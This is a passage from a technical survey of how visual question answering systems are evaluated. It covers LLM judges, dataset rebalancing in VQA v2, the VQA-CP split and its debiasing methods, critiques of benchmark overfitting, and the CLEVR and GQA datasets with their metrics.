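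One way around the problem is to make models write short answers, but Mañas and colleagues argue that this changes the model to suit a flawed metric. Another is to check whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, as *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models on Dense Text* (2024) does alongside ANLS. If the reference is "blue", that rule accepts "The car is blue" but also "The car is not blue".

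String comparison stops working for longer answers. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) uses a benchmark whose reference answers are whole paragraphs. Across 13 test conditions, the string-comparison metric ANLS stayed between 0 and 8.7 out of 100, while scores from a language model judge ranged from 37 to 92.

### Language models as judges

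A judge is a second model that reads the question, the reference answers and the system's answer, and decides whether the system's answer is correct. In LAVE, the version built by Mañas and colleagues, the judge receives eight worked examples, then gives a reason and a rating from 1 to 3, which the program converts to 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge does not receive the image, and adding a written description of it made almost no difference on average.

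LAVE and VQA accuracy were compared by how well their scores correlated with people's scores. The figures below are rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean that the metric and people ordered the answers identically. BLIP and BLIP-2 are VLMs, and the judge is GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

| Answers judged | VQA accuracy | LAVE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.1 | 68.9 |
| BLIP-2 on the VQA dataset's second version (ten references) | 71.5 | 74.3 |
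| BLIP-2 on Visual Genome questions (one reference) | 41.2 | 60.2 |
| BLIP, trained on Visual Genome, on the VQA dataset's second version | 84.9 | 83.6 |

The judge helped most where there was only one reference answer, since exact matching then gives any rephrasing a 0. It did slightly worse than exact matching in the last row. BLIP's answers were wrong more often than BLIP-2's, and the judge accepted some of the wrong ones. It passed "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" for "What does this device generally do?" The system could have copied "sink" from the question without using the image.

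Newer judges agree with people far more often. Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, checked 250 answers and found that exact matching agreed with people on 52.0% of them, and a GPT-5.4 judge on 93.2%. The benchmark's own scores come from a smaller judge, Qwen 2.5-14B, so the 93.2% doesn't directly apply to them. *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark on scientific diagrams, had three graduate students mark answers as correct, incorrect or unattempted. Its judge matched the students' majority mark 97.5% of the time, and 94.3% of the time on the 70 most subjective cases. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.937 between the judge and the majority, and 0.915 among the students.

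These figures are not directly comparable with LAVE's, because the models have improved and the human graders worked under different conditions. The people in the LAVE study saw the picture and the question but no reference answer, and they often disagreed with one another. The graduate students had the reference answer and followed the same grading guidelines as the judge, which makes agreement easier. If a reference answer is wrong, a judge and a student who both rely on it may well agree on the wrong mark.

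Model judges seem to do worse when they have no reference answer and must rely on the image. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether a given verb described an image, for 100 images. Both accepted more verbs than people did, and the two models differed considerably from each other. The task involved naming activities rather than answering questions, but a VQA judge without reference answers would have much the same job.

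Even a small error rate can distort a comparison if the errors are mostly in one direction. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of the right ones. A system whose true accuracy is $A$ then gets a measured score of

$$A(1 - r) + (1 - A)f$$

Suppose the judge accepts 8% of wrong answers ($f = 0.08$) and rejects 2% of right ones ($r = 0.02$). A true accuracy of 60% is then measured as 62%, and a true accuracy of 20% as 26%. The weaker system gains more because it gives more wrong answers for the judge to accept. If the 60% is a VLM's accuracy with the pictures and the 20% its accuracy without them, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36, and the pictures appear to matter less than they do.

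## Do rebalanced datasets stop models from guessing?

If "yes" is nearly always the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock", one remedy is to add pictures for which the answer is "no". Goyal and colleagues did this for the whole VQA dataset. For each question, they looked for a second, similar photograph with a different answer, so that the wording alone could not determine the answer. The enlarged dataset, VQA v2, came out in 2017.

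Zhang and colleagues had already balanced yes/no questions about clip-art scenes by having people edit a scene until the answer flipped. Nobody could edit photographs that finely at the time, so Goyal and colleagues had workers choose existing photographs for which the answer was different.

### How workers found the second picture

For each question, a program retrieved the 24 photographs closest to the original, comparing them by their feature vectors from an object-recognition network. A Mechanical Turk worker then saw these photographs with the question and the original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer.

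A question "made sense" for a new picture if everything it assumed was true of that picture. "What is the woman doing?" assumes a visible woman, so a photograph without one did not qualify. Ten other workers then answered the question for the chosen picture, and their most common answer became its reference answer. The chosen photograph was among the five most similar to the original about 43% of the time, twice as often as if workers had picked at random.

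The result has about 1.1 million pairs of a question and an image, almost double the original number, with some 13 million answers.

Goyal and colleagues balanced each question separately because a model could still guess from the question if the answers were balanced only over the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions beginning "Is there a clock", all with the answer "yes", and 100 beginning "Is the man standing", all with the answer "no". Overall, "yes" and "no" are equally common, but a model that has learned the two openings gets every question right without a picture. In the real dataset, the answer to "Is the man standing" questions was "no" 69% of the time. To make the answer uncertain given the question, $p(a \mid q)$, the dataset has to include the same question with different answers for different pictures.

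For 22% of the questions, about 135,000, workers reported that none of the 24 similar photographs was suitable. Sometimes the object was too small for the similar photographs to include it. In other cases the alternative answer was rare, as with bananas that aren't yellow. A larger choice of photographs would have helped with some of these, but COCO may contain no picture for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". For another 9% or so, workers chose a picture, but the ten new workers mostly gave the original answer, either because people disagreed or because the worker who chose the picture had made a mistake.

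Rebalancing made the answers to each type of question much more varied. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, rose by 56% on average across question types. "Baseball" overtook "tennis" as the most common answer about sports, and frisbee, skiing and surfing became more frequent.

### What happened to the scores

Goyal and colleagues trained and tested several systems on the old and new data. They included HieCoAtt, a 2016 system that weights both the words of the question and the regions of the image, and MCB, which won the 2016 VQA contest.

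| System | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training (half), new test | New training (all), new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| 2015 classifier | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

(VQA accuracy in percent. The "half" column uses a new training set about as large as the old one.)

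The systems trained on the old data scored six to seven points lower on the new test, and so did the question-only model, as one would expect if part of every system's score had come from guessing. The new pictures may also be harder, since a system has to notice a small difference between two similar photographs, but that cannot explain the question-only model's drop, since it receives no pictures. MCB lost 10.8 points on yes/no questions, 3.2 on numbers and 3.3 on the rest, so the loss was mostly on the questions that were easiest to guess.

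Training on VQA v2 brought MCB's accuracy back to 59.1%, close to where it started. The question-only model recovered much less, and the gap between the two widened from 12 points on the old data to 16 on VQA v2. By this measure, images matter somewhat more in VQA v2.

A stricter test is whether a system answers correctly for both pictures in a pair. HieCoAtt, trained on the old data, did so for 13.5% of the pairs and gave the same answer for both pictures in 59.9%. After training on the balanced data, it got both right for 17.7% and repeated its answer for 49.4%. A system that is right about half the time would get both right for about a quarter of the pairs if its successes on the two pictures were unrelated. HieCoAtt fell short of that because it so often gave the same answer for both pictures, which can normally be right for only one of them.

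### Why 43% is still possible without the picture

A question-only model gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it should get at least one of them wrong, but it could still get more than half of all items right. Out of 100 old questions, 22 have no second picture, so an ideal guesser can get them all right. The other 78 form pairs. If nine of these pairs have the same answer for both pictures, the guesser can get all 18 of those items right, plus one item in each of the remaining 69 pairs. That gives $22 + 18 + 69 = 109$ of the 178 items, or about 61%, before counting the partial credit that VQA accuracy gives to minority answers.

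Real question-only models fall well short of this ceiling, and they do much better on yes/no questions than on others. Goyal and colleagues report that on the official test split, always answering "yes" scores 61.2% on yes/no questions, and the question-only model scores 67.0%. The model gets only 31.6% on number questions and 27.4% on the rest, for 44.3% overall. If the mix of question types is about the same as in the original dataset, more than half of that total comes from yes/no questions.

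A more basic reason is that balancing weakened the priors but did not remove them, as Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. The training and test splits share the remaining priors, so learning them still raises a model's test score. Giving the most common training answer for the question's opening words still scores 32.1% on VQA v2, down from 35.1% on the original dataset.

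### Changing the priors between training and test

Agrawal and colleagues therefore kept the existing questions but divided them differently, so that the usual answers in training differ from the usual answers in the test. Their dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), has two versions, one made from the original VQA dataset and one from VQA v2. Both use only the training and validation splits of those datasets, because the organisers keep the answers to the official test questions private.

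A program first groups all questions that share both their opening words and their reference answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes into the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" goes into a different group. The program then assigns each group to either the training set or the test set, so that no combination of opening words and answer appears in both.

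Assigning the groups at random could leave the test full of words that a model had never met in training. The program avoids this by going through the groups in turn:

1. It puts the current group into the test split, unless that group is already in the training split.
2. It updates a list of the words in the test groups' openings and answers that the training split does not yet contain.
3. It finds the unassigned group that covers the most words on the list and puts it into the training split.
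4. It stops when the test split holds about a third of the data, and puts everything left into the training split.

The version made from VQA v2 has about 438,000 training questions and about 220,000 test questions. The training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions, and the thousand most common training answers cover 96% of the test answers. But the frequency of those answers differs between the splits. For colour questions, "white" and "black" are common answers in training, while "red" is the most common in the test. For sports questions, the common answer changes from "tennis" in training to "baseball" in the test.

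Agrawal and colleagues retrained existing systems on these splits. SAN (Stacked Attention Networks), a widely used system, narrows down the relevant region of the image in two rounds. NMN (Neural Module Networks) builds a network for each question from small parts with separate jobs, such as finding or counting dogs. The last row shows GVQA, which they designed for the purpose.

| System | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
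|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| 2015 classifier | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 73.38 | 38.94 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |
| GVQA | 48.24 | 31.30 | 72.03 | 57.99 |

SAN lost more than half of its score and MCB nearly 40%. The falls were largest on question types with few possible answers. MCB lost 37 points on yes/no questions, ending below chance, and its score on number questions fell from 37.5% to 12.0%. On the other questions it lost 11 points. Since the photographs are of the same kind in training and test, the scores fell because the systems had learned answers that no longer applied, not because they had become worse at recognising objects.

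It is less clear how much the systems are at fault for this. In the version of VQA-CP made from the original dataset, the usual answer to "Is there a..." questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test, and every system's accuracy on them fell by about 70%. Predicting "no" is reasonable for a system trained on almost no "yes" answers to these questions. VQA-CP does show that systems rely on the prior when it is strong, but ordinary photographs and questions would hardly produce such a reversal between training and test.

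### A system that separates looking from answering

Agrawal and colleagues' Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA) model uses separate parts to work out what to look for in the image and what kind of answer to give. For example, "What color is the dog?" requires finding the dog and naming a color. In most systems, a single network does both, so it can learn to associate such questions directly with "white".

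The visual part receives the question without its opening words, so that it can't learn which answers go with which opening. It finds the relevant region of the image and runs about 2,000 small classifiers on it, one for each concept, which might detect "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part receives the whole question and predicts which of 50 clusters, such as colours, the answer belongs to. A final part combines the two outputs, so if the predicted cluster is colours, it returns "black". For yes/no questions such as "Is the cone green?", a program instead extracts the word "green", and a small network checks whether the visual part has found green in the relevant region.

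GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, against 25.0% for SAN, whose image-attention method it uses. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions. On questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical, GVQA scored 22.1% and SAN 21.7%. MCB, which has a stronger image network and no protection against priors, still scored higher overall. On the ordinary VQA v2 split, GVQA was nearly four points behind SAN, as one would expect, because priors help on that test and GVQA cannot use them. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that future systems use the usual answer only when they have low confidence in what the image shows.

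### Methods for removing the prior

Over the next two years, researchers proposed at least ten methods for raising scores on VQA-CP. Nearly all of them change how an existing system trains. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) sorts the methods into several families.

The largest family adds a question-only branch, a second network that tries to answer without the image. In one version the two networks compete. The branch tries to guess the answer from the main system's internal representation of the question, and training pushes the main system towards representations from which the branch cannot guess. Other versions combine the two networks' predictions during training and discard the branch afterwards. If $p$ is the main system's prediction and $b$ the question-only guess, the simplest way of combining them is

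$$\hat{p}(a) \propto p(a \mid v, q)\; b(a \mid q)$$

Training adjusts the main system so that $\hat{p}$ gives the right answer, but only $p$ is used at test time. Suppose that for "Is there a..." questions $b$ gives 0.9 to "no" and 0.1 to "yes", and that the main system still gives both answers equal probability. If the right answer is "no", the combined prediction is already 0.9 and the penalty is small, $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$. If the right answer is "yes", the penalty is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, over twenty times as large. The main system therefore learns mostly from the examples that go against the prior. In a method called Learned-Mixin, the main system sets the weight of $b$ for each question, and one variant adds a penalty to keep that weight from falling to zero. RUBi, another well-known method, also uses a question-only branch in training and drops it for testing.

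Reweighting has the same effect more directly by giving less weight in training to examples whose answers are easy to guess from the question. Other methods create synthetic counterexamples, for instance by hiding the object or word the answer depends on and changing the reference answer to match.

Some methods train a system to attend to the image regions people looked at when they answered. These methods did well on VQA-CP, but a later re-examination found that training a system to attend to random regions worked at least as well, so the gains evidently did not come from learning to look in the right place.

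### Goodhart's law

Scores on VQA-CP v2 rose quickly. RUBi reached 47.1% and the Learned-Mixin variant 52.0%, against 38.8% for BUTD (bottom-up top-down attention), a popular system that many of the methods started from. BUTD weights the objects detected in the image. Teney and colleagues, who included Kafle and Kanan, argued on three grounds that much of this progress was spurious. They saw it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

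The test answers are roughly the inverse of the training answers, because the re-split puts each combination of opening words and answer in either the training set or the test set, but not both. An answer that is common in training for a given opening will be rare in the test, and vice versa. A method can do well by learning to avoid the usual answer, without getting any better at using the image. Some methods even took the question's opening words as input, the same information the program used to make the splits.

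VQA-CP has only a training and a test split, so most researchers also used the test split to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This usually inflates scores a little, but it matters much more here because the test split is supposed to represent an unknown distribution, and the settings that suit it are likely to be quite different from those that suit the training data.

Finally, researchers checked that their methods did no harm on ordinary data by training and testing a new copy of the model on VQA v2. This copy behaves differently from the one tested on VQA-CP. The answers in VQA v2 are already fairly balanced, so a method that avoids the usual answer has little effect there.

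Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with deliberately useless methods. The simplest method guesses at random, in proportion to how often each answer occurs in training for the question's opening words. An inverted version weights each answer by one divided by that frequency, so if the training answers for an opening are "no" 95 times and "yes" 5 times, it says "yes" 95% of the time. A third method runs BUTD but blocks its top-ranked answer. To measure performance on ordinary data properly, they also held out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions and tested the same trained systems on them.

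| Method | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Random guesses, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| BUTD | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| BUTD, favourite answer forbidden | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
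| BUTD, random-image training | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |
| GVQA | – | 31.30 | 57.99 | 13.68 | 22.14 | 48.24 |
| Learned-Mixin variant | – | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |

The inverted guesser uses only the first few words of the question and ignores the image. It still beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, and its overall score was slightly higher than GVQA's. A simple program can identify which of the three kinds a question belongs to more than 99% of the time. Based on the figures in the table, using the inverted guesser for yes/no and number questions and plain BUTD for the others would therefore score about 56%, four points above the best published method.

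The random-image method is the most instructive because it resembles the published methods. Teney and colleagues gave BUTD extra training examples that paired a question with an unrelated photograph, and trained it to give the original answer a low score on these. An unrelated photograph is no evidence for the answer, but in a question type where the training answer is nearly always "no", lowering the score of "no" raises that of "yes". The system learns to answer "yes" when the picture is unhelpful, which happens to be right on the VQA-CP test.

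At a strong setting, the method raised BUTD's test score from 38.8% to 55.4% but lowered its score on the held-out training questions from 64.7% to 54.2%. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, showed a fall of only 2.7 points and so missed most of this loss. At a milder setting, the method gained two points on the "other" questions of the VQA-CP test and lost about as much on the held-out ones. Unshuffling, a published method, did better when trained on "other" questions alone, gaining 4.7 points on the test and losing 0.8 on the held-out questions. There was some real improvement, but it was far smaller than the headline gains.

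Teney and colleagues didn't recommend abandoning VQA-CP, but they asked researchers to test the same trained system on both held-out and shifted data and to concentrate on the "other" questions, which are hard to answer correctly by luck. For new benchmarks, they recommended including several kinds and degrees of shift, because a single known shift is too easy to exploit.

### Tests that leave the training data alone

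Two later benchmarks keep the ordinary training split and change only which test questions count, so models don't need retraining and can no longer benefit from simply reversing what they have learned.

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a benchmark built from GQA, a dataset of photographs with questions written by a program. GQA sorts its questions into groups by subject, such as the colour of roses or the objects on walls. GQA-OOD keeps the groups in which some answers are clearly more common than others. It counts an answer as rare, or part of the "tail", if it appears at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. If a group had four answers with counts of 60, 20, 12 and 8, the average would be 25 and the cut-off 30, so all but the first would be in the tail. The benchmark scores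 tail questions and the rest separately. It also has a validation set with the same kind of shift in answer frequencies, so researchers can tune their models without using the test set.

A model that saw only the question scored 34.8% on questions with common answers and 24.0% on those with rare answers. BUTD scored 49.1% and 42.1%. LXMERT, a larger system pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, scored 57.7% and 49.8%. When the right answer was rare, LXMERT gave one of the common answers instead in 25% of cases, and in 42% under a stricter definition of rare.

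Kervadec and colleagues also tested a system that received the annotators' list of objects in each picture instead of the picture. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that systems guess the usual answer largely because they fail to recognize what is in the image, so better vision might reduce guessing without any special training. The clip-art result in the previous sections points the other way, because a near-perfect scene description barely helped on yes/no questions. The GQA system was trained on data whose answers were already partly balanced, which may explain the difference.

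Debiasing lowered BUTD's score on rare answers (the tail) from 42.1% to 35.7% with RUBi and to 32.2% with Learned-Mixin. Both methods also lowered its score on common answers. On VQA-CP v2, by contrast, Kervadec and colleagues list Learned-Mixin at 52.0%, the highest score of any system they compared.

*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) studies a different kind of shortcut, which uses the picture as well as the question. In the VQA v2 training data, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. A system that has learned this rule will fail on "What sport field is in the background?" when there is a soccer field behind the tennis player.

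Researchers ran an object detector on each training picture, then used a program to search for combinations of question words and detected objects that often go with a particular answer. The program kept a combination as a rule if it applied to at least about eight examples and predicted the right answer at least 30% of the time. This produced about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combine words and objects. A classifier made from these rules alone scored 42.3% on the VQA v2 validation split, close to the 44.1% scored by a question-only network.

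The benchmark, VQA-CE (for "counterexamples"), consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. Any system trained on VQA v2 can be tested on it directly. The table gives results for the debiasing methods, all applied to the same BUTD system.

| System | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 validation, all | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 15.95 | 44.12 | 11.59 |
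| BUTD | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 |
| + RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 |
| + Learned-Mixin variant | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 |
| + the same, with synthetic counterexamples | 58.95 | 53.55 | 34.36 |
| + random-image training | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 |

Methods that raised accuracy by up to 19 points on VQA-CP raised it by at most half a point on the counterexamples, and some lowered it by several points on the full validation split. RUBi, which Dancette and Cadène had helped develop, made BUTD worse on both. The strongest system in the study, ViLBERT, used no debiasing. It was pretrained on a large collection of captioned web images and scored 39.2% on the counterexamples and 67.8% overall.

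The low scores on the counterexamples are harder to interpret than the comparison between methods. Dancette and colleagues take the drop of about 29 points from the overall score as a sign that all the systems use shortcuts. But the selection leaves out many easy questions. "Yes" and "no" are much less common answers among the counterexamples, and both the rules and a system that examines the picture are likely to get a question wrong if its answer is unusual or disputed. Some drop would therefore occur even in a system that used no shortcuts. Still, some of the rules match the systems' behaviour closely enough to suggest shortcuts. BUTD and ViLBERT always answered "skateboarding" when the question contained "sport", "this" and "what" and the picture showed a skateboard, even when that was wrong.

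### Where VQA v2 stands now

Goyal and colleagues reported a best score of 62.3% on the official VQA v2 test. By 2021 LXMERT had reached 69.9% on the validation split. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) classed VQA v2 as "saturated", meaning that people attribute the remaining errors to faults in the benchmark. Developers tend to stop reporting such benchmarks and move to harder ones. By then, for example, several had dropped GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the results they published with new models.

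Many VQA v2 questions are faulty. Vendrow and colleagues drew 600 at random, had several leading models answer them, and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 352 of the 600, or 59%, as ambiguous or badly posed, the highest share among the fifteen benchmarks they examined. One discarded question was "Does the baby have socks on?", about a picture in which it is impossible to tell. The share of faulty questions is larger than the reported error rates of leading models, so a difference of a point or two between two high scores is weak evidence of which model sees better. Their standard is stricter than that of VQA accuracy, which allows for disagreement among annotators.

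Researchers also continue to work on debiasing older systems. The 2025 paper *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* still calls VQA-CP the main benchmark for bias, and the methods it compares score around 63% on VQA v2.

Researchers now often use VQA v2 questions in other experiments on VLMs. *Words or Vision* (2025) used 1,000 of the validation questions to test how ten VLMs respond when a written description contradicts the picture. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues used the yes/no questions to study language priors in nine recent VLMs, including several from the Qwen3-VL series. They note that VQA-CP shifts the answers between training and test but doesn't pair individual questions with images that contradict the prior. For that, they used VLind-Bench-LP, a set of pictures that defy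 common sense, each with a statement that the model has to judge true or false.

Their measure starts from the answer the model gives when it receives only the text. It then estimates how far each word of the question and each region of the image pulls the model's answer towards or away from that text-only answer. A high value means that the text pulls towards it and the image does little to counteract that pull. On VLind-Bench-LP the value predicts wrong answers quite well: a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen right one 84% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On VQA v2's yes/no questions the figure for one 8-billion-parameter model was 64%. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this lower figure because errors on ordinary photographs have many causes besides priors.

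They also trained eight VLMs further on VQA v2's yes/no questions and tested them on VLind-Bench-LP, a fairly direct test of whether balanced data stops a modern model from guessing. Average accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.5%. Training on the same questions with an added penalty for relying on the text-only answer raised it to 69.0% and beat ordinary training for seven of the eight models, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. The small effect of the balanced data alone is not surprising, because the extra training was light and the models had already absorbed priors from enormous amounts of text.

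## What do CLEVR, GQA, OK-VQA and VizWiz test that VQA does not?

VQA v2 and VQA-CP changed how often each answer occurs but kept the original dataset's kind of question, which mostly takes a single step. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) classed only 3% of VQA v2's questions as compositional, meaning that they chain several steps, such as finding a table, then the apple on it, then the apple's colour. Few VQA questions need specialised knowledge, and workers who could see the picture wrote all the questions. CLEVR, GQA, OK-VQA and VizWiz each change at least one of these properties.

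| Dataset | Images | Source of the questions | Number of questions | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (2016) | 100,000 rendered scenes of simple shapes | A program | 999,968 | Reasoning in known steps |
| GQA (2019) | 113,018 photographs | A program working from annotations | 22.7 million, cut to 1.7 million | Reasoning in steps about real scenes |
| OK-VQA (2019) | 14,031 COCO photographs | Paid workers | 14,055 | Outside knowledge |
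| VizWiz (2018) | Phone photographs by blind people | The photographers, speaking aloud | 31,173 | Real requests, many of them unanswerable |

### CLEVR

When a system gets a VQA question wrong, the cause might be poor object recognition, poor reasoning or a lack of common sense, and the score doesn't show which. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) makes recognition easy in order to test reasoning. Each scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, so there are only 96 kinds of object. A program places the objects at random and renders the picture. Common sense doesn't help, because any cube is as likely to be purple as brown.

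Every question has a matching sequence of operations. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" it is:

1. Take all the objects and keep the cylinders.
2. Check that exactly one is left.
3. Find everything behind it.
4. Keep the cubes, and check again that exactly one is left.
5. Report its colour.

The program has 90 families of such sequences. It picks one, fills in the details, runs the steps on its list of the objects in the scene to get the answer, and words the question using one of about four templates. It rejects questions without a unique answer and questions with an unnecessary phrase, such as "behind the cylinder" in "the cube behind the cylinder" when the scene has only one cube. It samples the questions so that the answers within each family are about equally common.

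This removed the language prior almost completely from questions about a single attribute. A question-only network named the right colour about one time in eight and the right shape about one time in three, which is chance. Some bias survived in other types of question. The network got 60% on questions about whether something exists, possibly because a longer description ("large red cube") is less likely to match anything. It got 42% on counting questions, since a scene of ten objects will contain one red cube more often than ten.

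The best system that Johnson and colleagues tested used SAN's attention method. It scored 93% on attribute questions with one spatial relationship. On questions like "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", it and every other system scored about 50%, the same as guessing "yes" or "no". The attention system could find an object and name its size, but it could not compare two sizes. It also scored lower when a question had two separate branches to combine (74%) than when the same number of relationships formed a single chain (92%).

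Knowing the steps also makes it possible to find questions that don't need all of them. In one scene, both cubes are brown, so a system can name the color of the cube behind the cylinder without finding the cylinder. Accuracy fell as the number of necessary steps rose, but not with the total number of steps. Similarly, a system can often find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" by checking the front half of the picture. When Johnson and colleagues removed such cases, the attention system did markedly worse on attribute questions with spatial relationships.

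Another CLEVR experiment trained systems on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then swapped the colours for the test. The attention system's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres, which came in all eight colours throughout, hardly changed. The system had learned a kind of language prior from an otherwise unbiased dataset. It was still using the picture a good deal, though, since a system that always followed the training colours would have scored zero.

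*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, describes this colour-swap test as an extension of CLEVR called CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test). CLEVR's main weakness is that it has few kinds of objects and attributes. Hudson and Manning argue that a system can memorise all their combinations, and Johnson and colleagues, who created the dataset, warned that a program hand-built for CLEVR might do well on it and be useless elsewhere.

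Counting, one of the skills CLEVR isolates, was still a weakness of VLMs in 2025. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested seven VLMs under controlled conditions and found that their counts depended heavily on the number and type of objects, their arrangement and any distracting objects. Training only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, raised accuracy by up to 21%. This suggests that the models had often extracted the number from the picture but failed to output it.

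### GQA

Hudson and Manning built GQA to combine CLEVR's control over the questions with real photographs. They started from Visual Genome, where people had marked the objects in each picture, their attributes and the relations between them. After cleaning up these annotations, they used a program to combine them with 524 sentence patterns, about half of which came from VQA questions. A slot in a pattern can hold a phrase that refers to further objects, as in "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?" For questions whose answer is "no", the program substitutes a plausible falsehood, such as "Is the girl eating ice cream?" when she is eating cake.

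Because each question has a known structure, the program can group questions precisely, such as those about the colour of apples, and then discard some with common answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer is "red" for 70 apples, "green" for 20 and "yellow" for 10, and that the most common answer may be no more frequent than the others combined. The program would drop 40 of the "red" questions, so always answering "red" would be right half the time instead of 70% of the time. The real procedure works down the list of answers in this way and keeps their order, so red remains the most common colour. Hudson and Manning kept the order deliberately. They thought VQA-CP might be unfair, because guessing the usual answer is legitimate when nothing better is available.

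Smoothing made guessing somewhat less effective. On GQA, a question-only model scored 41.1% overall, 22.7% on open questions and 61.9% on questions with two possible answers. On VQA v2, it scored about 27% on open questions and 67% on two-answer questions, though VQA accuracy gives partial credit and GQA accuracy doesn't. Common answers still have an advantage, which is why *GQA-OOD*, discussed in the previous section, exists.

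MAC, the best system at the time, answers in a series of small steps over the question and the picture. It scored 54.1% on GQA, against 89.3% for people. Replacing the English question with its underlying program raised the score to 59.7%, so misunderstanding the wording accounted for only a small part of its errors. Longer questions were easier, perhaps because the extra words give clues, but questions with more reasoning steps were harder.

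### GQA's five extra measures

Hudson and Manning added five measures to accuracy. **Consistency** checks whether a system contradicts itself. Let $Q$ be the questions it answered correctly and $E_q$ the questions whose answers follow from the answer to $q$. Then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{number of questions in } E_q \text{ answered correctly}}{|E_q|}$$

For example, suppose a system correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" Three other answers follow:

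| Question that follows | Right answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plate to the right of the apple? | yes | yes |
| Is there a red fruit to the left of the plate? | yes | no |
| What is the white thing to the right of the apple? | plate | plate |

The system gets 2/3 for this set. If it answered only one other question correctly, and also got right every question that follows from it, its consistency is the average of 2/3 and 1, or 83%. If it had got the apple question wrong, that question would not have counted, and its consistency would have been 100%. Consistency therefore has to be reported with accuracy, since a system can look more consistent by answering fewer questions correctly.

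**Validity** is the share of answers of the right type, such as a colour for a colour question. **Plausibility** is the share that make sense for the object, such as red rather than purple for an apple. The program checks this by looking for the same pairing anywhere in the dataset. **Distribution** compares how often the system gives each answer with how often that answer is correct, and a lower score is better. In GQA, **grounding** is the share of a system's attention that falls on the part of the picture the question or answer refers to.

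| System | Accuracy | Consistency | Validity | Plausibility | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question type | 28.9 | 51.8 | 89.0 | 75.3 | 130.9 |
| Question only | 41.1 | 68.7 | 96.4 | 87.3 | 17.9 |
| Question and picture | 46.6 | 74.6 | 96.0 | 84.3 | 7.5 |
| BUTD | 49.7 | 78.7 | 96.2 | 84.6 | 6.0 |
| MAC | 54.1 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 84.5 | 5.3 |
| People | 89.3 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 97.2 | – |

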